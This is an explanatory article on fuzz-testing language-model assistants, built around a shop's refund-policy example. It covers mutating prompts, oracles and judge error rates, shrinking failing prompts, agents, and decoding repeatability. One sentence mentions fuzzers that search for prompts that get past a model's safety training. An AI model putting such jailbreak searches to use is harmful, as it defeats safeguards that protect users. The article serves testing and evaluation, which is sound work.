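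The judge's score indicates how close a prompt is to causing a failure, which the other criteria in this section do not. In the "bad!" example, coverage guidance worked because an input that met one condition was measurably closer to the crash. Neither neuron coverage nor the distance between two answers is linked to failure in this way. With the score, a prompt that gets a hesitant, half-complete answer replaces one in the archive that gets a flat refusal, and the fuzzer continues from there. However, the judge now affects the search as well as the verdict. If it scores a harmless story as dangerous, the fuzzer will use its budget on more such stories. A type of failure that fits none of the 20 cells can enter the archive only under a wrong label.

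## How does a fuzzing campaign on prompts run, step by step?

For example, an online shop might use a language model as its customer-service assistant. The shop refunds any purchase within 30 days of delivery, with no exceptions, and the assistant's standing instructions include this rule. The owners want to know whether the assistant gives the 30-day period no matter how a customer words the question.

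A campaign can reuse AFL's loop by adding a check that each mutation preserves the question in the prompt and an oracle that evaluates the answer. The pseudocode below extends a loop that Ren and colleagues used on text models.

```
corpus   = seeds, each with an expected answer and weight 1
covered  = everything the seeds cover
failures = empty list

while tests_run < budget:
    seed   = pick from corpus, in proportion to weight
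    mutant = mutate(seed)
    if not same_question(seed, mutant):
        continue                          # discard before running
    answer, trace = run(assistant, mutant)
    tests_run += 1
    if oracle(answer, seed.expected) == FAIL:
        add (mutant, answer) to failures
    if trace covers anything not in covered:
        add trace to covered
        add mutant to corpus with seed.expected and weight 1
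        raise seed.weight, up to a maximum
    else:
        lower seed.weight, down to a minimum

group the failures, then shorten one prompt from each group
```

Here a failing mutant joins the corpus if it also raises coverage. Ren and colleagues add failing mutants only to the list of failures. Their rule saves budget, since the mutants of a failing prompt often fail in the same way, but the fuzzer then never explores further from a failing prompt.

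### Choosing seeds

Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs and stopped after generating 10,000 mutants. The shop could take its seeds from past chats. "How many days do I have to get a refund?" is an obvious seed. "Can I still send this back after three weeks?" and "I've gone off the lamp that came yesterday, what now?" are also useful because they bring up the rule in different ways, and small edits to the first question would rarely produce either of them.

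The tester writes down the expected answer for each seed and runs all the seeds before the campaign starts. A seed that already fails needs no fuzzing, and its mutants would fill the report with copies of a known problem.

### Mutating prompts without changing the question

Ren and colleagues used three mutators: replacing words with synonyms, changing the tense and repeating words. They rejected word swaps because exchanging two words can completely change a sentence's meaning, as with "The shop owes me a refund" and "I owe the shop a refund." Another language model can paraphrase the whole prompt, and a context mutator can put a harmless remark in front of it. The table shows what these mutators might do to the first seed.

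| Mutator | Mutant | Same question? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | How many days do I have to obtain a refund? | Yes |
| Synonym | How many days do I have to get a replacement? | No, it asks about exchanges |
| Tense | How many days did I have to get a refund? | Yes, though it hints that the period is over |
| Repetition | How many days, how many days do I have to get a refund? | Yes |
| Paraphrase | By when must I claim my money back? | Yes |
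| Paraphrase | How long does it take to get a refund? | No, it asks about processing time |
| Added context | My aunt sent me a kettle. How many days do I have to get a refund? | Yes |

The assistant might correctly answer the second paraphrase with "five working days", and the oracle would wrongly report a failure because the answer doesn't mention 30 days.

Such errors build up as the fuzzer mutates its own mutants. If each mutation preserves the question 95% of the time, 86% of prompts still contain it after three mutations and 60% after ten. Coverage guidance probably makes this worse, because a prompt that has changed subject is more likely to look new, so the fuzzer keeps it. One remedy is to limit the number of mutations. *CoCoFuzzing* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested models that name or summarise code. Its mutators inserted code that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged,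 such as unused variables. Such code made up 9.25% of the average program after one mutation and 59.60% after ten. The study stopped at three mutations, which kept the share below 30%, close to the 28% that earlier research had found in real software.

A validity check catches many of the remaining errors. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict one in U-Fuzz, a fuzzer for assistants that store facts between conversations. Each seed comes with a list of protected fields, such as the person, attribute and time period the question is about. A language model may write the new wording, but it doesn't choose what to change or decide whether the result is acceptable. The fuzzer accepts a paraphrase only if the protected fields are intact and the new wording adds no condition that could alter the answer. For heavier rewrites, a second check compares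 the meaning of the original and rewritten prompts. It can reject a mutant but can't approve one by itself.

For the refund question, the protected fields would be the subject (refunds, not exchanges) and the information requested (the customer's deadline, not the shop's processing time). "How long does it take to get a refund?" fails on the second field because it is about processing time.

Meng and colleagues also decide whether a mutant is valid before they run it. A tester who checked afterwards could easily dismiss a real failure, because a strange answer makes the question look strange too. However, a strict check rejects some valid prompts, and the odd phrasings it rejects may be the ones that confuse the assistant.

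Some mutations change the expected answer on purpose. U-Fuzz can replace the subject of a question with one for which the answer is known, or with one the assistant has no information about. In the shop, "How many days do I have to use a gift card?" might have a different known answer, while a question about a loyalty scheme that doesn't exist should get no number of days. These mutants test whether the assistant responds to a change in the question, since an assistant that replied "30 days" to everything would pass all the paraphrase tests.

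### Running the tests and picking the next seed

Each test starts a fresh conversation with the same model version, standing instructions and decoding settings. The fuzzer saves these with the prompt and the answer, because the prompt alone may not be enough to reproduce a failure.

After each run, the fuzzer updates its coverage record using any of the criteria from the previous section. The shop has black-box access, so suppose its fuzzer keeps a prompt if the answer's embedding is far enough from those of all earlier answers. The first few hundred mutants might all get some version of "You have 30 days from delivery." Then the fuzzer tries the prompt about the aunt and the kettle, and the assistant replies, "You have 30 days. As this was a gift, we refund the person who paid." The answer is correct, but it differs enough from earlier answers that the fuzzer adds the prompt to the corpus.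 A later mutation adds "for Christmas" after "kettle", and the assistant replies that Christmas presents have an extended refund period of 60 days. The fuzzer reached this failure by mutating a prompt that had received a correct answer, much as AFL reached "ba" through "bo".

Updating coverage after every mutant is worthwhile because a fuzzer that measures the coverage of ten near-copies together may keep all ten, even if only one added new coverage.

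The weights in the pseudocode follow a scheme from *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026), a fuzzer for applications in which several language-model agents work together. All seeds start with the same weight. If a mutant increases coverage, the fuzzer raises the weights of its parent seed and of the mutator by a fixed step, and otherwise it lowers them. An upper limit keeps the fuzzer from selecting one productive seed too often. A lower limit gives every seed some chance of selection, since a seed can fail to produce anything new many times in a row by bad luck.

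A fuzzer that chooses only by weight can leave simple combinations untried. Meng and colleagues therefore begin each round by listing every valid combination of a seed, a mutator and the particular word or fact to change. The fuzzer works through this list before it makes any extra variants, and gives up on a combination after a set number of failed attempts to write a valid mutant. The share of combinations it has run is also a coverage measure that anyone can understand. For example, a tester can see that nobody has yet tried the past tense on the question about the lamp. CoCoFuzzing instead tried all ten of its mutators at every step and continued from the mutant that activated the most new neurons. With a limit of three mutations, that takes up to 30 runs per seed, which is practical for a small model but much less so for an assistant that needs several seconds per answer.

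### Oracles for text

The simplest oracle for the refund example is an exact rule. A short program extracts every refund period from the answer and reports a failure unless 30 days is the only one. A cruder rule that searches for "30 days" would wrongly pass "The usual 30 days don't apply to Christmas presents" and wrongly fail "You have thirty days". Exact rules give the same verdict every time, but they only work if the tester knows the right answer and can recognise it in many phrasings.

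A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how the answers to two related inputs must relate to each other. A tester can check it without knowing the right answer. If the assistant answers equivalent questions with 30 days for one customer and 60 for another, at least one reply is wrong. An assistant that wrongly tells everyone 14 days would still pass, because this relation checks only consistency. Other relations require the answer to change. For example, if the shop extends the period to 45 days, the assistant must update its answer to the same question.

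*Differential testing* gives the same prompt to two or more systems and reports any disagreement. Software testers use it on compilers and other programs that have several independent versions. The shop could compare its current assistant with the version it plans to install next month. A disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong, and two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, which the test would miss.

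Both methods have to decide whether two answers are equivalent. For refund periods, the tester can compare the extracted numbers. That doesn't work for questions like "Was the reply polite?" or "Did the assistant promise anything it can't deliver?", so testers usually use a model as judge. The judge can apply almost any standard the tester can put into words, but when failures are rare, its mistakes can easily outnumber the real failures.

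### How judge errors swamp rare failures

Suppose that the campaign produces 10,000 answers, of which 10 are truly wrong. The judge detects 90% of wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct ones. It will report about 9 of the 10 wrong answers and about 100 of the 9,990 correct ones. Only 8% of its reports are real, although the judge is right about 99% of all answers. (A judge that approved everything would be right about 99.9% of them.)

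*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the general formula. With false-alarm rate f, detection rate d and true failure rate r,

share of answers reported = f + (d − f) × r

Here that is 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.001, or 1.089%, which makes 109 reports. With no failures, there would be 100. If the false alarms are independent, their number varies by about 20 in either direction between campaigns, so the tester can't tell from the count whether the assistant ever failed.

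Measured judges are often less accurate than this one. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters checked a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with 88.3% of them. The judge rejected 97% of the wrong answers but also 15% of the right ones, sometimes because they lacked detail. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found the opposite pattern in judges of feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They recognised over 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. The table applies these rates to the shop's 10,000 answers.

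| Judge | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | True reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 1% | 90% | 9 | 100 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 15% | 97% | 10 | 1,500 |
| *Beyond Consensus* | under 4% | under 25% | 2 or 3 at most | up to 400 |

Refund periods are easier to judge than legal answers or programming advice, so the shop would probably get better results than those in the last two rows. But correct answers are so much more common than wrong ones that even the lenient judges in *Beyond Consensus* could report hundreds of false failures alongside two real ones.

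Whether a judge more often misses bad answers or flags good ones depends on the judge and the task. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-focused model Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were wrong solutions they accepted. Judges can also refuse to answer. In *UDHRBench*, Fanar's safety filter made it refuse to judge some answers, disproportionately the bad ones, so a fuzzer that silently skips refused cases will miss some of the failures it is looking for.

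A second judge would remove some of the false reports, but judges tend to make the same mistakes, so many would remain. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 8 of the 9 true reports and only 1 of the 100 false ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 92 wrong verdicts by one judge on HealthBench, a set of medical questions and answers, and had three other language models judge the same cases. They repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected from independent errors. At that rate, about 56 of the shop's 100 false reports would survive the second judge. FLARE has a second agent review each reported failure, but both agents work from the same logs and specification, so its check is likely to have the same weakness.

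The tester can also correct the total statistically, by measuring f and d on a human-labelled sample and solving the formula above for r to estimate the true failure rate. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends for judges of customer-transaction agents. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small set of human labels with a large set of automated verdicts. These corrections work well when failures are common, but rare failures require an extremely precise value of f. If the shop measured its judge's false-alarm rate as 0.9% instead of the true 1%, the estimate would be 21 failures instead of 10, and if it measured 1.1%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. Measuring the rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require people to label about 38,000 correct answers, nearly four times as many as the campaign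 produced.

So for rare failures, it is practical to have a person read every report. Reading 109 answers takes an hour or two and removes the false reports, but it doesn't recover the failure that the judge missed. With a judge like the one in *Beyond Case Law*, there would be 1,500 reports to read. An exact rule is better wherever one is possible, even if it covers only part of what the tester cares about.

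### Removing duplicates and shortening a failing prompt

A campaign that finds the Christmas failure will usually find it many times, in prompts that mention a kettle, a scarf or a bicycle. Without AFL's record of transitions, the tester has to group failures by their content. In the refund example, a natural choice is to group answers by the wrong period they give, so all the "60 days" answers go together and a "14 days" answer starts a new group. This can merge failures with different causes, since the assistant might also say "60 days" to customers who mention a faulty product. Grouping by parent seed instead splits failures with the same cause into several groups.

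Shortening the prompts helps to sort this out. The tester deletes a piece of the failing prompt and runs it again. If the assistant still gives the same wrong answer, the deletion stands; if not, the piece goes back. The pieces start out large and get smaller, and the process ends when no remaining piece can go. Software testers call the systematic version *delta debugging*. It might go like this:

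| Prompt | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hi, hope you can help. My aunt sent me a kettle for Christmas and it leaks. How many days do I have to get a refund? | 60 days | Starting point |
| My aunt sent me a kettle for Christmas and it leaks. How many days do I have to get a refund? | 60 days | Keep the cut |
| How many days do I have to get a refund? | 30 days | Undo the cut |
| My aunt sent me a kettle for Christmas. How many days do I have to get a refund? | 60 days | Keep the cut |
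| My aunt sent me a kettle. How many days do I have to get a refund? | 30 days | Undo the cut |
| For Christmas. How many days do I have to get a refund? | 60 days | Keep the cut |

Triggering the failure requires the mention of Christmas but not the leak. If the scarf prompt and the bicycle prompt shrink to the same sentence, the tester can merge them into one finding.

Every shortened prompt must pass the validity check again. "For Christmas. How many days do I have?" no longer mentions refunds, so a wrong number there proves nothing. The answer must also be wrong in the same way as before, or the tester may end up with a different failure. The method also relies on repeatable answers. If the assistant says 60 days only half the time, a single run can make an essential word look irrelevant or the reverse, so the tester has to run each version several times. The result isn't always the shortest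 possible prompt, because it might be possible to remove two pieces together but not separately.

### Conversations and agents

When a chat runs over several messages, the input is the whole conversation. A customer may mention Christmas in the first message, argue about postage in the next two and ask about the refund in the fourth. If each message could be any of 20 typical ones, there are 20 possible one-message inputs and 160,000 possible four-message inputs. Mutators can insert, delete or reorder turns as well as reword them, and a tester who shortens a failing conversation can begin by deleting whole turns.

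Many assistants also keep a memory between conversations or use tools, such as a program that looks up orders, so their answers depend on the state of these systems too. In U-Fuzz, each seed consists of a memory state and a question, and only one of them is changed at a time so that the tester knows which change caused a difference. U-Fuzz can rephrase the question, or keep the question and update a stored fact, delete it or change an unrelated one. Suppose the shop's refund period used to be 14 days and the assistant's memory holds both the old note and the new one. The assistant fails if it ranks the old note above the new one when it looks up the answer, even though everything in its memory was correct when stored.

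A test can also change the state for later tests, for example if the assistant saves a note about the conversation. Meng and colleagues therefore run the original and the mutant on separate copies of the memory. If a system doesn't allow copying, they recreate the state by replaying the whole earlier conversation in a new session.

U-Fuzz was tested on four memory systems with histories from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. In 8,000 runs per system, it found between 45 and 73 distinct failures on average, fewer than one per hundred runs. Changing only the question found more failures than changing only the memory on three of the systems, and fewer on the fourth, Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of linked items. Question changes produced failures faster but also stopped producing new ones sooner. The oracle's verdicts did not affect which mutants the fuzzer kept, so an oracle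 error could make the failure count wrong without changing the search.

Unlike language models, the tools they call are ordinary programs whose code coverage a fuzzer can measure, as *ToFu* (2026) does. However, *ToFu* generates inputs for one tool at a time and leaves to future work the bugs that appear only after a series of individually valid calls. Those bugs may be the majority, since *ChainFuzzer* (2026) reports 365 distinct vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 agent applications, and 82.74% of them required more than one tool. In the shop, the order program might give the delivery date in one time zone while the refund program counts days in another. Each program works correctly by itself, but together they would refuse a refund on day 30.

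When an application has several agents, the order in which they act is part of the input. FLARE, by Hui and colleagues, reads the application's source code and uses a language model to extract a specification of what each agent may do and the orders in which the agents may act. It measures coverage as the share of these behaviours and orders that have occurred. Three of the researchers checked the 64 parts of the extracted specifications by hand and found three errors. FLARE keeps the user's request fixed because a different request would need a different specification. It varies the order of the agents, the model behind an agent and the model's temperature, so its campaigns give up fixed decoding for more variety.

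FLARE found 56 failures specific to multi-agent systems across 16 open-source applications, according to the paper's abstract, or 61 according to its introduction. For example, one application that makes short videos was set to prevent any agent from speaking twice in a row. The agent that assembled the video also had to announce that the work was finished, but this setting prevented it from doing so, and the program got stuck in a loop.

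The oracle can be simpler when the target is an agent, because an agent's actions leave records. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, a short program can search the payment database for refunds granted after day 30, so no judge has to interpret the conversation. *Catching One in Five* describes an earlier benchmark that scored agents by the final state of a database. Such a check avoids a judge's blind spots, but it doesn't show where in the conversation the agent went wrong.

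Some fuzzers, such as LLM-Fuzzer, which Hui and colleagues used for comparison, use the same loop to search for prompts that get past a model's safety training.

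## Why do testers set temperature to zero and hold top-p fixed?

Most steps of the refund campaign assume that the assistant gives the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. The fuzzer runs each mutant once, and the tester later reruns shortened versions of the prompts that failed. If the assistant samples its tokens at random, these steps become less reliable or need many more runs. Testers set the temperature to zero to remove the random sampling, although answers can still vary a little for numerical reasons.

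### What a repeatable answer gives the tester

Suppose a prompt gets the wrong answer "60 days" in a quarter of sampled answers. A developer who tries the prompt once will probably see the correct answer and may dismiss the report. The developer would need 11 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Checking a fix is just as slow, because 11 correct answers in a row would still occur 4% of the time if the fix had done nothing. With greedy decoding, one run is enough to reproduce the failure or check the fix.

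Repeatable answers also let the tester attribute a changed answer to the mutation. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong refund period 10% of the time, however the customer words the question. A tester who samples one answer to a seed and one to its mutant will get a right answer to the seed and a wrong answer to the mutant in 9% of pairs, even though the mutation had no effect. The tester could compare failure rates instead, but distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 runs of each prompt (at 5% significance and 80% power). Under greedy decoding, only the prompt changes, so the mutation must have caused any new answer.

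That cause may be trivial, though. If two tokens have almost equal scores, nearly any change of wording can reverse their order. A failure that appears after the tester adds "My aunt sent me a kettle" doesn't prove that mentioning gifts causes the failure. The tester would have to try other remarks, perhaps about the weather, to see whether they also trigger it.

Shortening a prompt takes a series of such comparisons. The Christmas prompt went through five shortened versions, and the failure remained after three of the cuts. If the assistant said "60 days" only half the time when a prompt mentioned Christmas, a tester who ran each version once would have a one in eight chance of seeing the failure after all three cuts, so the final prompt would probably keep words unrelated to the failure. Running each version up to five times raises that chance to 91%, but takes up to 25 runs instead of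 five.

Software developers save inputs that caused failures and rerun them on later versions. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for another widely used coverage-guided fuzzer, describes a mode that reruns saved inputs without mutating them. The shop could likewise rerun its saved failures on next month's assistant. With sampled answers, the comparison would be biased, because the shop saved only prompts that had failed. If 40 saved prompts each fail half the time, about 20 will pass on the next run even if the update has no effect on them, and the shop might credit the update with fixing them.

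The remaining reason is that one greedy run per prompt takes less computing time than several sampled runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, describe both as common ways to evaluate a language model, and their own sampling experiments used up to 64 runs per question on a set of competition mathematics problems. If each answer takes five seconds, 10,000 mutants take about 14 hours with one run each and more than nine days with 16. With a limit of 10,000 answers, a tester can try 10,000 different prompts under greedy decoding but only 625 if each gets 16 answers. Yuan and colleagues still recommend several sampled runs to anyone who has the computing resources.

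### How unstable targets mislead a fuzzer

Developers of ordinary fuzzers also want repeatable targets. LLVM advises users to make the code under test as deterministic as possible, because random decisions that don't depend on the input make fuzzing inefficient. For example, a program that seeds its random-number generator from the system clock can run different code each time, even if the end result is the same. The fuzzer then treats two similar inputs as very different, and its corpus fills up with redundant inputs.

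AFL++ measures this problem as *stability*, which its *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* defines as the percentage of transitions between blocks that stay the same when the fuzzer repeats an input. A value above 90% is usually fine, and one above 80% is still acceptable. Below that, the developers recommend countermeasures, although a fuzzer can find bugs in targets with a stability of little more than 20%. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* explains that at low values, the fuzzer has difficulty telling real effects of a mutation from "phantom" ones. Some targets are random by design. When AFL++ fuzzes the database program SQLite, for example, an input that generates a random number takes a different path each time.

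A campaign on prompts can suffer from phantom effects too. Suppose 2% of sampled answers count as new under the shop's embedding criterion only because their wording differs by chance. In 10,000 tests, the fuzzer would add about 200 prompts that produced no new behavior. It would also raise the weights of the seeds they came from, and so use more of its tests on those seeds. A tester who has to sample can estimate the size of this problem in advance by running the seeds several times and counting how often a repeat alone raises coverage.

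In their guidance, the AFL++ developers prefer a 90% stable target that covers every transition to a fully stable one that ignores 10% of them, because even an unstable transition gives the fuzzer some information. Greedy decoding makes a language model much more stable, but it excludes every answer that only sampling would produce.

### Activations that sampling cannot change

Whether sampling corrupts the coverage signal depends on where the tester measures it. A chat model processes the whole prompt before the software draws the first token of the answer. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it (*causal attention*), so the activations on the prompt are the same at every temperature. The logits for the first token of the answer are also the same, because the model computes them from the last position in the prompt (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not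 Taken*).

RACC uses hidden states from the prompt, so its value doesn't depend on the temperature. A fuzzer guided by RACC could sample answers at a temperature of 1 and keep the same mutants as at zero, provided it ignores the answers when it updates the corpus. It could even measure coverage without generating an answer. The other reasons for fixed decoding still apply, because replay, attribution and shortening all depend on the answer.

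Activations on generated tokens depend on sampling. Once the software draws a different token, that token becomes part of the text the model reads, and all later activations can change. If a question has 50 tokens and its answer has 500, generated tokens account for 91% of the weight in an average over the whole conversation. Two runs of the same prompt could then differ in coverage as much as two different prompts do.

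Measuring only the prompt also has a drawback, because it ignores answers that can help the fuzzer find failures. The fuzzer reached the Christmas failure through the kettle prompt, which it had kept because the answer was unusual. A criterion based on the prompt alone would have had to accept or reject the kettle prompt without that information.

### How temperature, top-p and the random seed interact

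Software usually divides the logits by the temperature first and applies top-p to the resulting probabilities. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses the token whose share of that range contains the number.

In the earlier example, the logits were 2 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne". At a temperature of 1, the tokens' probabilities were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and a top-p of 0.9 removed "Melbourne". The table shows the final probabilities at several temperatures with top-p held at 0.9, and the chance that two independent runs choose the same token.

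| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | removed | 79% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | removed | 61% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 39% |

"Melbourne" is allowed again at a temperature of 2 because the first two tokens together have only 81% of the probability. The same top-p therefore allows different tokens at different temperatures. OpenAI recommends changing temperature or top-p but not both in its developer reference page, *Create chat completion*. Holding top-p fixed lets a tester change only the temperature between campaigns. Two programs with identical settings can still produce different distributions if they apply temperature and top-p in different orders. Applying top-p first would remove "Melbourne" in every row.

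The figures in the last column are for a single token, and two runs are much less likely to agree on a whole answer. If two runs agreed on each token 98% of the time, they would produce the same 50-token answer 36% of the time.

Top-p has no effect at temperature zero, because greedy decoding always chooses the highest-scoring token and top-p never removes that token. Researchers often fix the other settings anyway. Bhatia and Obraczka (2025), in *Transforming Decoder-Only Transformers for Accurate WiFi-Telemetry Based Indoor Localization*, set the temperature to 0 and top-p to 1, switched sampling off and fixed the random seed, although switching sampling off would have been enough. The extra settings are harmless, and they can matter if a program replaces zero with a very small temperature to avoid dividing by zero. At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens whose logits differ by 0.01 still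 have probabilities of 73% and 27%, so a top-p of 0.9 would keep both.

At any positive temperature, a fixed top-p limits which tokens the software may draw but doesn't make the draws repeat. For that, the tester also has to fix the *random seed*, the starting value of the program that generates the random numbers. (This is unrelated to the seeds that a fuzzer mutates.) The same random seed produces the same sequence of numbers. Suppose that at temperature 1, "Canberra" occupies the range from 0 to 0.731 and "Sydney" the rest. If the first random number is 0.80, every replay with that random seed produces "Sydney".

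Sampling with a fixed random seed is a serious alternative to greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal compare it to a simulation that uses random numbers but gives the same result each time from the same seed. They add that the model's weights, the full text it receives, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment must also stay the same. A tester could run each prompt with five random seeds and record which one produced a failure. This would let the tester see less likely answers and still replay any failure.

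Fixing the random seed is less useful for attribution. Suppose a mutation raises the probability of "Canberra" from 73% to 81%. The same random draw of 0.80 now produces "Canberra" instead of "Sydney", although both prompts would often produce either answer. After the first difference, the remaining random numbers apply to different texts. One pair of answers with the same seed is therefore weak evidence of how much the mutation matters.

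### Greedy decoding does not find the most probable answer

It is tempting to describe the greedy answer as the one the model is most likely to give. But a sequence built from the most probable token at each step need not be the most probable sequence. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant, "Can I still send this back after three weeks?" The correct answer is yes. Imagine that the first two tokens of the reply have these probabilities:

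| First token | Second token | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (55%) | comma (40%) | 22% |
| Yes (55%) | full stop (35%) | 19.25% |
| Yes (55%) | but (25%) | 13.75% |
| No (45%) | full stop (90%) | 40.5% |
| No (45%) | comma (10%) | 4.5% |

Greedy decoding chooses "Yes" and then a comma, which has a probability of 22%. The most probable sequence is the wrong answer, "No" followed by a full stop, at 40.5%. It is more probable because a full stop almost always follows "No", while the probability of "Yes" is split among several continuations. A greedy test would pass this prompt, although the assistant would tell 45% of customers "No" at a temperature of 1.

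Lowering the temperature gradually doesn't lead to the most probable sequence either. The chance that the reply begins with "Yes" rises from 55% at a temperature of 1 to 60% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.1.

Finding the most probable sequence for certain is rarely practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of 20 tokens. *Beam search* is a compromise that keeps several of the best partial sequences at each step. Keeping two would find the "No" in this example. Beam search is as repeatable as greedy decoding, but takes more computation and can still miss the most probable sequence in a longer answer. Greedy decoding is a repeatable way to get one answer with little computation, but testers can't defend it as a way to find the model's typical answer.

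### Which 2026 models still accept these settings

Many recent commercial models no longer let testers choose the temperature. Most of them are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove temperature and top-p from any request that uses reasoning. Developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so testers can't set either parameter. They can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but a campaign at temperature zero then tests the model without reasoning. If the shop's assistant normally reasons, its customers may see different failures from the ones the campaign finds.

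The same restriction applies to the token probabilities OpenAI's interface can otherwise return, so a fuzzer can't use them for coverage while the model reasons. OpenAI has also deprecated the random-seed parameter in its Chat Completions interface. It promised only a best effort to repeat results with the same seed, and told developers to watch a field in the response for changes to its systems.

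Google still accepted a temperature setting for Gemini 3, but its *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the same advice and mentions complex mathematics and reasoning in particular. Looping is a plausible result of greedy decoding, because no random draw can break a repetition once it starts. A campaign at temperature zero might therefore report failures that customers on the default setting would rarely see.

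The software developer Schmalbach reports that Google tells developers in its guide for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite that these models ignore temperature and top-p, and that future generations will return an error if a request includes them.

Anthropic tightened its rules in stages. It told developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 support neither, according to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. OpenRouter says the parameters are ignored, but a developer reports an error for any value other than the default in a forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, and asks what can replace temperature zero. Both accounts could be right if OpenRouter removes the parameters before it forwards a request.

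Moonshot AI fixes top-p at 0.95 on its model kimi-k2.6 and doesn't let developers change the temperature either. Testers of that model therefore can't get the repeatability that temperature zero is supposed to provide.

A model that silently ignores the temperature is a bigger problem for testers than one that returns an error, because the fuzzer would record "temperature 0" next to sampled answers and the tester might trust a single run per prompt. Before the campaign, testers can check for this by choosing a prompt that needs a long answer and sending it 20 times. If nearly every answer is worded differently, the setting probably has no effect.

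Testers of these models can still fix the model version, the system prompt and the reasoning effort. But they have to treat each answer as one sample of many and report failures as a rate, such as 7 wrong answers in 20 runs. Only testers who run a model with published weights on their own machines can be sure of controlling the temperature, top-p and random seed.

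## Does temperature zero give the same output every time?

Temperature zero often doesn't give the same output every time. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the logits can change slightly between runs because of rounding combined with the way servers process many requests together. A slight change is sometimes enough to give a different token the highest logit.

### Why the order of addition matters

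Computers store the numbers in a language model in *floating-point* formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the exact sum of 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum.

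BF16, a 16-bit format common for running language models, stores 7 binary digits after the leading digit. FP16 stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the total is 1.0078125 if it adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds each of them to the 1 in turn. In FP32 both orders give the same total.

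### How other people's requests change the order

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab disputed a common explanation for varying answers, that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order and so make the order of addition unpredictable. Its paper *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and getting identical results every time. Some GPU programs let each core add to a shared total as soon as it finishes, but the calculations that generate text normally don't need this.

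The size of the batch matters instead. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and runs them through the network together. The GPU programs that carry out each calculation, called *kernels*, divide the work according to the batch size. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add their partial results. This changes how the same terms are grouped, as in the example with 1,000, 4 and 4.

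Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying a batch of 2,048 rows by a matrix, then multiplying the first row alone by the same matrix. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products, each up to a million in magnitude. Repeating either calculation gave identical results.

A kernel is *batch-invariant* if a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests are processed with it. Most are not. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same answers twice, so its operator can fairly call it deterministic. But a tester who sends one prompt doesn't control what other customers send at the same time, so repeating the prompt can produce a different answer. According to Thinking Machines, this is the main reason nearly all commercial services vary at temperature zero, and it also happens on hardware other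 than GPUs.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding errors don't change which token greedy decoding chooses, because the top token leads by a wide margin. Yuan and colleagues give an example where the margin was small enough for the choice to change. In one run of a question, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In a run on a different configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the rest of the answer could diverge after that word.

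*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, running in FP16, with each text processed alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In all 62, the logits of the top two tokens had differed by less than 0.05, although only 4.3% of all choices were that close. As a control, each text was run alone a second time. This produced no changes, so batching must have caused the 62.

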